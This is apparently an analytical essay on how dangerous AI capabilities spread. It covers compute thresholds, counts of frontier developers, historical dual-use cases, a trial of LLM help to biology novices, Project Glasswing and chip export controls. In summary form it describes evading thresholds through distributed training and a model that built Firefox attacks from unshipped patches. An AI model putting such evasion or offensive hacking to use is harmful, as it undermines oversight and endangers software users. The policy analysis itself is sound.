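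The number of developers is uncertain too. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Nvidia are on the list only because of models close to the compute threshold. Where a developer published too little, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also named 22 models that might be above the threshold. Some developers have since stopped competing at the frontier, including Inflection, which stopped in 2024 when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff.

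Counting developers by training compute also misses those that build strong models with less of it. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 each took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the twelve developers counted, though both released some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

Developers are not fully independent of one another either. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and train on each other's outputs, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5. Models that share a pre-training run, a teacher or a recipe form a lineage, and there are surely fewer lineages than developers. Regulators who must test each system need to count models, while anyone trying to negotiate a halt needs to count developers. The number of lineages matters for accidents, because a flaw in a shared method could appear in every model that uses it.

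The twelve developers come from four countries, with seven from the United States, three from China, and one each from France and Saudi Arabia. Among the larger set of models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes over half to American developers and a quarter to Chinese developers, whose share has been growing.

Roughly ten organisations had a model within about eight months of the public frontier in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon in the United States, and Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. ByteDance, Xiaomi and MiniMax were close behind. About as many organisations had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, although the frontier advanced a lot in between.

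The number of models trained with more than a given amount of compute grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) lists two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, five in 2020, 32 in 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 whose compute Epoch could not confirm. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection is 61 in the conservative scenario, where spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and 528 in the aggressive one, where spending reaches $1 trillion.

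Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. At the mid-2025 ratio of 2.75 models per developer, 235 models would come from about 85 developers. The actual number of developers would probably be lower, because established companies keep releasing new models, which raises the ratio. In the median scenario, only 11 models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030. A regulator that kept its threshold at 10^26 FLOP would therefore be monitoring dozens of companies, only a few of them near the frontier.

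### How compute thresholds lose their force

Large training runs are visible because they need thousands of chips in a few known places, so lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sets much lower thresholds for a proposed treaty to halt work on superintelligence. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs.

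At the illustrative rent of $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, one of 10^24 costs $1.4 million and one of 10^22 costs $14,000. A single server with eight H100s could finish the 10^22 run in 36 days. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP would multiply the number of actors to watch by about 125 if a = 0.7, and by 1,000 if a = 1.

Peter Barnett of MIRI explains in *The Closing Window* why governments may have to keep lowering compute thresholds for AI training. A threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model trainable below the threshold is harmless. As software improves, a dangerous model may need less compute than the threshold allows, so governments must lower it. Later, the training run may fit on clusters too small for anyone to track.

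The thresholds are in FLOP, so cheaper chips do not affect this calculation. For a dangerous ability assumed to need 10^26 FLOP today, the table shows how long the requirement takes to fall to each level. The last column is for about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a gaming card running at 10^14 useful FLOP per second performs in a year.

| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | EU line, 10^25 | MIRI's ban, 10^24 | MIRI's monitoring, 10^22 | One gaming card for a year |
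|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |

Barnett's limiting case is a single consumer card, at which point control through compute would probably become infeasible. The times in that column are almost certainly too short, because a gaming card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently, and many of the software gains behind the fast rates may not work in such small runs. Faster cards would shorten the times, but only modestly. The columns for MIRI's thresholds are more realistic. Scher and Shah's forecasts for matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, at 2 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, are already below the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban.

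Barnett gives no dates. He argues that clear points of no return do not exist, because nobody knows how widely chips can spread before tracking fails, or what a system will be able to do until someone trains it. Governments might recognise such a point only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. The years in the table are based on published rates and an assumed 10^26 FLOP, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If costs fall tenfold each year, an error of that size moves every date by two years.

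Barnett ranks the changes by how hard they would be to undo. Governments could fix failures in chip monitoring and, with difficulty, round up hardware that had spread. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a published method. For that reason, MIRI's proposed treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks the small number of researchers able to advance the frontier might help, because a government could not easily recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

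An actor could also stay under a threshold through distributed training, which spreads one large run over several small clusters, each of them legal, connected over the internet. Barnett cites a 2026 project that pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model this way, with participants who did not have to trust one another. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run produces, though a competent group might disguise that traffic.

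Developers can also use more compute to run a model instead of to train it. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this use of compute would derail regulation based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea on benchmark data in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed roughly 111,000 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times.

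Scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute did better at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds are still useful, a conclusion that suits MIRI, which hosted the project. But an attacker who needs an ability only a few times could accept the higher running cost and train with a tenth of the compute, a saving equal to about two years of software progress at threefold a year. Using more tokens to make up for less training works less well on hard tasks. When Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming.

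### From able actors to critical attempts

An actor that can afford a dangerous system may not want to build one. Epoch searched Microsoft's releases because the company has enough hardware for large-scale training, but none of the 33 models it lists is Microsoft's. Buying access to someone else's model is usually cheaper, and the better those models get, the less reason an actor has to train its own. The share of capable actors that build a system could therefore fall even as the number of capable actors rises. Those that still want their own will include states and companies that need secrecy or do not trust a foreign supplier.

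The same developer can also make several critical attempts. A company that builds three dangerous systems in succession takes the risk three times, though the risk is perhaps lower once it has learned from the first. The number of attempts may therefore be closer to the number of models than to the number of developers.

Open weights make the number of actors who can train a model much less relevant. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once someone publishes such a model, the relevant number is how many people can pay to run or fine-tune it. People who run it unchanged are not making a new first attempt, though they may give it instructions and tools that its developer never tested. Fine-tuning can create a system that nobody has tested. The number of actors who can train such a model is then mainly a count of those who could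 release it, and only one of them has to do so for others to get it.

Barnett points out that even developers who keep a model's weights private cannot prove to other states that they have deleted every copy, because ordinary training spreads copies over many machines. Rivals might still suspect a country of keeping a dangerous system that it had given up.

The time between the first and tenth actors becoming able to build a system may matter more than how many eventually can. If each attempt carries an independent 5% risk of irreversible failure, the chance of at least one failure is 40% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, so it hardly matters whether the final number of actors is 500 or 18,000. If the risk is 0.1%, the chance is 1% after ten attempts and 39% after 500, so the total matters a great deal. People who think careful developers can get the risk that low should therefore worry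 about the many later actors, while those who expect it to stay high should worry about the first few.

With a = 0.7 and one able actor at the start, the number of able actors reaches ten after 3 years if costs fall 3-fold a year (g = 3), after 17 months if g = 10, and after about 10 months if g = 60. If all budgets also triple each year, the first two times fall to 18 months and 12 months. About ten of Epoch's twelve developers had released a model above 10^25 FLOP by August 2024, 17 months after GPT-4. A capability level should spread faster than the ability to use a fixed amount of compute, because followers can also use better software and learn from the leader's model.

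After the first actor can build the system and before the tenth can, only a handful of companies and governments would have to agree on testing it or holding it back. Ten actors in four countries would find it hard to agree, and 126 would find it much harder.

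## What earlier dual-use technologies did as they became cheaper

When more actors gain a capability, the danger grows only if enough of them use it to do harm. Dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, offer some evidence on whether they do, because several became cheap years ago. DNA synthesis, uranium enrichment, small drones and code-breaking hardware all became affordable to far more actors. The number of actors doing harm grew quickly only with drones. Four cases are too few to estimate what share of capable actors do harm, but the reasons they differ are useful for thinking about AI.

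### Reading and writing DNA

DNA sequencing reads the order of the chemical units in a strand of DNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked sequencing costs at the laboratories it funds since 2001. By 2022, sequencing a human-sized genome cost about $500, a 190,000-fold drop over two decades, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. The cost fell about 1.8-fold a year on average, but very unevenly. It dropped by at least three quarters during 2008 alone, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines.

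The series covers the cost of routine production, including staff, machines and chemicals. It leaves out developing better methods and most of the work of interpreting the results, much as the cost of a final training run leaves out the experiments that led to it.

Synthesis matters more for misuse. The biotechnology analyst Carlson (2022) published prices he had collected since 2000, mostly by phoning people in the industry. Others named his graphs of these prices "Carlson curves".

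| Year | Short DNA strand, dollars per base | Whole gene, dollars per base |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.15 | 4.00 |
| 2006 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2009 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 2017 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The price of a gene fell 200-fold in 14 years, or about 1.5-fold a year, while the price of short strands fell only threefold. Carlson warns that these prices need not keep falling. Suppliers often sold below cost and went bankrupt, so prices could rise when the survivors stop selling at a loss. His update, synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), adds that nobody has released performance figures for new synthesis machines since 2008, so outsiders know roughly what a gene costs to buy but little about what it costs to make.

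Two virus syntheses drew public attention to the trend. In 2002, researchers in New York State reported making poliovirus from synthetic DNA in a three-year project that cost about $300,000. Critics called the work irresponsible, and some in the US Congress objected to its publication. In January 2018, a Canadian team published a paper on synthesizing horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Biosecurity specialists said the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate, while the journal's reviewers judged that the benefits, including a possible vaccine, outweighed the risk.

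Cheap synthetic DNA reached laboratories worldwide, but nobody is known to have attacked people with a synthesised pathogen. Adalja (2015) notes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that a US commission predicted in 2008 that there would be an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such biological attack came. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 did not depend on cheap synthesis, because the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

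Several things may have held others back. Many synthesis companies check their customers and orders, an international treaty bans biological weapons, and few people want to use them. A shortage of skill probably mattered too. We cannot tell from the absence of attacks which of these mattered most, or whether they will still hold people back as prices fall further.

### Uranium enrichment by centrifuge

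Most uranium can't be used in a bomb until it is enriched, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium in gas form. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's description of the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that used a different method, centrifuges, to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thinks such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The comparison exaggerates the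 fall in cost because Oak Ridge produced far more, and the $20 million estimate leaves out the bomb itself.

By 1960, American officials were concerned that gas centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) describes declassified documents from that year in which one official estimated that 20 to 30 other countries had the necessary skills. A contractor's team of no more than 15 people, helped by a design from the Soviet programme, had a small group of linked centrifuges running within 15 months. The contractor estimated that a highly industrial country would need about five years to produce weapons material, and a non-industrial country about eight with outside help. In 1964 it raised its estimate for highly industrial countries to eight years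 if they had no knowledge of the American work.

Gas centrifuge technology then spread by theft and sale. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s, and Pakistan used the technology for its own weapons programme. Khan's network later supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea, as *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes.

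Even so, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counts just nine nuclear-armed states. Only Pakistan clearly got its first weapons from centrifuges. South Africa also built a few bombs but then dismantled them.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp concludes from 21 centrifuge programmes that technology stopped being a barrier to nuclear weapons during the 1970s and 1980s, but most countries were satisfied with being able to build one if they ever needed it. He says they valued their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and many shared the general condemnation of nuclear weapons. He attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to institutions that could not run a research programme.

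Kemp may underrate the technical obstacles. Libya and Iran bought designs and parts from Khan's network, a risk they probably would not have taken if they could easily have developed centrifuges alone. The 1964 study also concluded that non-industrial countries could not develop centrifuges by themselves, though factories and tools have improved greatly since then. Either way, the number of states with the ability grew much faster than the number with weapons.

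The spread of uranium enrichment has done harm even though no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon.

### Small drones

Armed drones began as state projects. The United States fired missiles from its Predator drone in Afghanistan in 2001, and the US Air Force later priced a system of four Predators, with their ground station, at $20 million in 2009 dollars. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small ready-to-fly drone, for $679. The Phantom could do very little of what a Predator did, so the two prices do not show the same capability getting cheaper. But it could be used to watch an enemy position from above.

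Armed groups took up commercial drones within a few years. The Lebanese group Hezbollah had flown a drone over Israel in 2004, but it was supplied by Iran. The Islamic State group bought commercial drones and adapted them, first for filming and then for attacks. In October 2016, one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. During the battle for Mosul, roughly four years after DJI's first Phantom went on sale, about 70 drones were in the air within a single day, according to the American general Raymond Thomas.

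Groups with a state sponsor have used much larger drones that are not sold in shops. In January 2024, an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with one. In Ukraine, both armies now use small drones in enormous numbers.

Most buyers of cheap drones did not want to hurt anyone, and attacks far from war zones have been rare. Small drones cannot carry much or fly far, and defenders can jam their radio links. Against larger drones, defenders have often had to fire missiles that cost many times as much as the target.

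Drones probably spread to armed groups faster than centrifuges spread to states because a group could buy a finished drone without setting up a research programme. Keeping a small aircraft stable used to take a skilled pilot, but the manufacturer's software now does it.

### A cipher that defenders replaced

From the late 1970s, the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) protected bank transfers and much other unclassified data. Sender and receiver shared a secret 56-bit key, one of about 7 × 10^16 possible keys. Anyone who could try them all could read the message, so the security of DES depended on the price of computing.

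Officials insisted that breaking encryption was still expensive. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) describes a congressional hearing in June 1997 at which the head of the FBI asked how long a $3 million supercomputer would take to break one message. The deputy director of the National Security Agency answered 7,000 years for a 64-bit key. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had published plans for a million-dollar DES-breaking machine four years earlier, but they had little effect on the public debate.

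The EFF, an American civil liberties group, then built a machine to settle the matter. Fewer than ten people worked on it, all part-time, and it cost under $250,000.

| Date | Who broke a DES message | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Volunteers with thousands of computers | 5 months |
| Early 1998 | Volunteers with tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | The EFF's machine | 56 hours |
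| January 1999 | The EFF's machine and volunteers together | about 22 hours |

John Gilmore, who led the Deep Crack project, said in the announcement from the publisher O'Reilly that if a civil liberties group could build a machine to crack DES encryption, practically anyone could, and that within five years a teenager might. By 2012, security researchers had put a service online that let the public recover a DES key in about 24 hours, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Crack*.

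Defenders could respond by using longer keys, because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. In 1998 the EFF advised users to move to Triple-DES, which applies DES three times with three keys. The U.S. government adopted a new standard, AES, in 2001. AES keys have at least 128 bits, and the EFF's machine would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

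Replacing DES took a long time, though. The 2012 service worked because a common Microsoft login protocol still relied on DES 14 years after the demonstration. New ciphers also don't protect old messages that an attacker has already recorded. It is hard to judge how much harm this did, because anyone who read other people's messages had reason to hide it.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

People can put explicit knowledge into words, drawings or computer files, but they learn tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, by practice or from someone who already has it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers to argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent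 much of the craft.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from attempts to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. Soviet designers set out to build the same device with Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

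Tacit knowledge explains only part of those delays. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which took a massive effort. According to the magazine Nautilus, an American weapons laboratory in the 1960s asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. After nearly three years they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. This is evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge, but the physicists never had to build the bomb, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim is mostly about turning a design into a working device. They also accept that somebody willing to take short cuts might put together a crude weapon fairly quickly.

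Biological weapons seem to depend on tacit knowledge at least as much. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied the large American and Soviet programmes as well as small ones, and concluded that information and expertise were not enough for success. Work organisation, management and social environment could also help or stall a programme. Secrecy hindered programmes because people who must hide their work cannot easily learn from one another. According to the publisher's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's 2015 book, such programmes have rarely achieved the expected results, regardless of investment.

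Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is her example of a terrorist group that ran into these limits. It had a great deal of money and members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and release biological agents, but nobody is known to have died from them. The cult did kill people with a chemical weapon, including 13 in its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its failure with biological weapons is reassuring about poorly run groups, but one case is weak evidence about what a competent group could do, and a group that fails with one weapon can still succeed with another.

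### A trial of AI help for beginners

If a lack of skill has held back biological weapons, AI systems might remove that barrier by teaching people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with harmless materials. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

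Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could use the internet and the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group was taught how to do the laboratory work, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

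The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so, a difference that chance easily explains. Participants succeeded most often at growing cells, where the success rate was 68.8% with LLMs and 55.3% with only the internet, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be slightly negative or substantially positive. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

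Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted much higher completion rates, 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group. The models do very well on written biology tests, but those scores may overstate how much the models help in a laboratory. Participants sometimes got wrong answers that they didn't know enough to spot, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work may teach a manual skill better than text does.

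The trial is still weak evidence that LLMs do not help. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It lasted eight weeks, which may be less time than a determined person would need. Two in five members of the LLM group never uploaded an image to the model, so many probably got less help than they could have. Other limits make real misuse look easier than it would be. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

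The models have also changed since the trial. The strongest one tested was GPT-5, which participants could use only in the last two weeks. By April 2026 an open-weight model scored higher on Epoch AI's general index. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so the figure of 1.4 applies to systems that are now more than a year old. It also applies only to beginners, because the trial did not include trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question.

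### Where AI departs from these cases

A trained model costs almost nothing to copy, so the spread of centrifuges is a poor guide to the spread of AI. Khan's blueprints reached only a few governments over some two decades, and each government still had to build a plant. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with an internet connection can download them the same day, although the largest models are expensive to run. Counting states is therefore a bad way to count the holders of an open-weight model, though it is a reasonable way to count nuclear actors.

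The restraint that Kemp describes may not carry over either. A country with centrifuges can benefit from making reactor fuel and stop there, because building a bomb takes a separate, visible decision. A highly capable AI system has no such stopping point, because the same model does both the profitable and the dangerous work. If building or first using such a system is a critical attempt, even an actor with entirely peaceful aims makes one.

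A model also contains know-how, so the record of copying the atomic bomb and the failures of bioweapons programmes are poor guides to how fast AI itself can spread. Ready-to-fly drones are a much better comparison. Soviet designers needed four years to copy the bomb even with a detailed description of it, whereas someone who downloads a model can run it without knowing how its developer trained it.

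The history of earlier dual-use technologies is still relevant where harm depends on physical work. A model can explain a laboratory technique without giving its user the manual skill to perform it, as the trial found with 2025 systems. In computer attacks, the model can do the work itself, as GLM-5.3 did when it attacked Firefox. This history is therefore more reassuring about AI-assisted biology than about AI-assisted hacking, but it becomes less reassuring about biology as models give better help.

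Drones are a poor guide to enforcement for AI because a trained model leaves few physical traces, whereas defenders can see a drone coming and investigators can collect the wreckage and trace the parts. The files of even Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, fit on a single portable hard drive, and the servers that run it look like any others. Nuclear programmes are a mixed comparison. Mackenzie and Spinardi note that American intelligence could follow South Africa's covert programme in reasonable detail, while Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge programme would be enormously difficult to detect. Training a frontier model is easier to notice than storing or running one, so a dangerous model is easiest to detect before it is finished.

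The DES case is the most hopeful, and free copying helps there, because a patch or a better cipher spreads as easily as an attack. It is a fair guide to software flaws, where defenders can replace what has become weak, provided they do it faster than the users of that Microsoft protocol did. It is a poor guide to pathogens, because nobody can replace people's immune systems as they would a cipher. It is also a poor guide to critical attempts, where a failure cannot be corrected and may itself be the first convincing demonstration of the danger. The EFF could show that DES was weak by breaking a test message in public, which harmed no one, and users then had years to respond.

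## What slows the spread and what the delay is worth

Defenders against AI-assisted attacks can expect to have months, roughly the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, whereas users of DES had years. Companies and governments can give defenders somewhat more time, and they decide how much defensive work gets done in it.

### A period for adaptation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

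Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable AI systems at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most capable systems keep getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to build them. A fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She concludes that a permanent ban on misusable AI would become steadily more invasive and less effective.

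Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep such models from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards. She accepts limited versions of these measures if their purpose is to gain time. Better forecasting also gains time by letting preparation start earlier. Much of the preparation she suggests needs no AI, such as screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and training the operators of power and water systems.

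*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability at a given level of diffusion. It argues that limiting diffusion gets harder as developers multiply, and that the limits block good uses as well as bad ones. Heim and Pilz make an exception for capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against. A short warning helps little against these, so they want governments to prepare ways to delay their spread substantially, including tighter control of compute.

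Toner does not apply her argument to losing control of AI systems, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. For critical attempts, a delay helps only if developers use it to make the attempts safer. If work done during the delay halved a 5% risk per attempt, the chance of at least one irreversible failure in ten independent attempts would fall from 40% to 22%. Without that work, the attempts would happen later but the chance would still be 40%.

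### Whether defenders used the time

AISI describes the four to seven months it measured on cyber tests as preparation time and warns that defenders have only a short window. By convention, people who find a software flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days so that the software's makers can fix it. Many organisations then take 30 to 60 days to install critical fixes, according to the Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. A flaw can therefore take four to five months to repair after it is found, which is longer than the low end of AISI's range.

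In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September, reserving its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. More public information is available about Mythos.

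Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about the first month, defenders at the company and its partners found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in the Firefox version two releases earlier. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

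Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. In November, VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, with only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). In two months, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

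The ledger probably undercounts fixes. VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The counts also exclude what partners repaired in their own products. But some of the findings may not matter. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that publishing the details before users have installed the patches would put those users at risk.

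Companies that own their code seem to have used the time better than volunteers did. In three weeks, business customers using the less capable Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own software. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers using only two of the 442 flaws. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or limited release may have worked by letting defenders fix them first. Even after a patch is written, users remain at risk until they receive it. GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

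On this evidence, another three months would have achieved much less without more people to check reports and write patches.

### How many months a brake buys

The formula for a follower's delay also shows what a brake is worth. If a brake multiplies a follower's cost by k, costs fall g-fold a year and the follower's budget stays the same, the brake buys:

**delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g**

If costs fall tenfold a year, doubling a follower's cost delays the follower by 0.69 ÷ 2.30 = 0.3 years, or about 3.6 months. The table gives the delay for other values.

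| Follower's cost rises | Costs fall 3-fold a year | Costs fall 10-fold a year | Costs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 4-fold | 15 months | 7.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 10-fold | 25 months | 12 months | 6.7 months |

A follower whose budget triples every year gets past a doubling of its costs in 2.4 months at the tenfold rate.

These are one-time delays, which make every capability level arrive later by the same amount. A factor that slows the yearly fall in a follower's costs has a more lasting effect, because the delay grows for as long as the slowdown continues. If the yearly fall slowed from tenfold to fivefold, a follower with a hundredth of the budget a level requires would wait almost three years instead of two, and one with a thousandth would wait 4.3 years instead of three. None of the factors considered below has been shown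 to slow the fall that much for years.

### Export controls and the rental loophole

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

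BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence when a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The limit applies to the combined computing of data centres that share work over a network, so splitting a job among them does not avoid it. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

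The limit is roughly 750 H100s, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At the H100 speed assumed in earlier sections, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about four months, but would take seven years to match GPT-5's estimated training compute. The rule therefore still allows developers to copy 2024 models, but makes it very hard to train a new flagship on rented Nvidia chips. It does not affect small groups outside the restricted countries.

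People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot told Reuters that both companies could face delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute abroad, expected the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. It had reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe.

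If the leading open-weight developer released a new record-setting model every 12 months instead of every six, the average lag would grow by three months, even if each model were as close to the frontier at release as before. That would increase a six-month lag to the nine months that some reports forecast. Releases by other developers would reduce the effect.

The rental rule can explain little of the gap measured in late November, because it had been in force for only about a week. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of GLM-5.5's delay to better safeguards against distillation, which predate the rule. Stronger American models and a revised index account for much of the change in scores. The rule is mainly a reason to expect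 the lag to widen in 2027, and the evidence for that comes from unnamed people describing plans.

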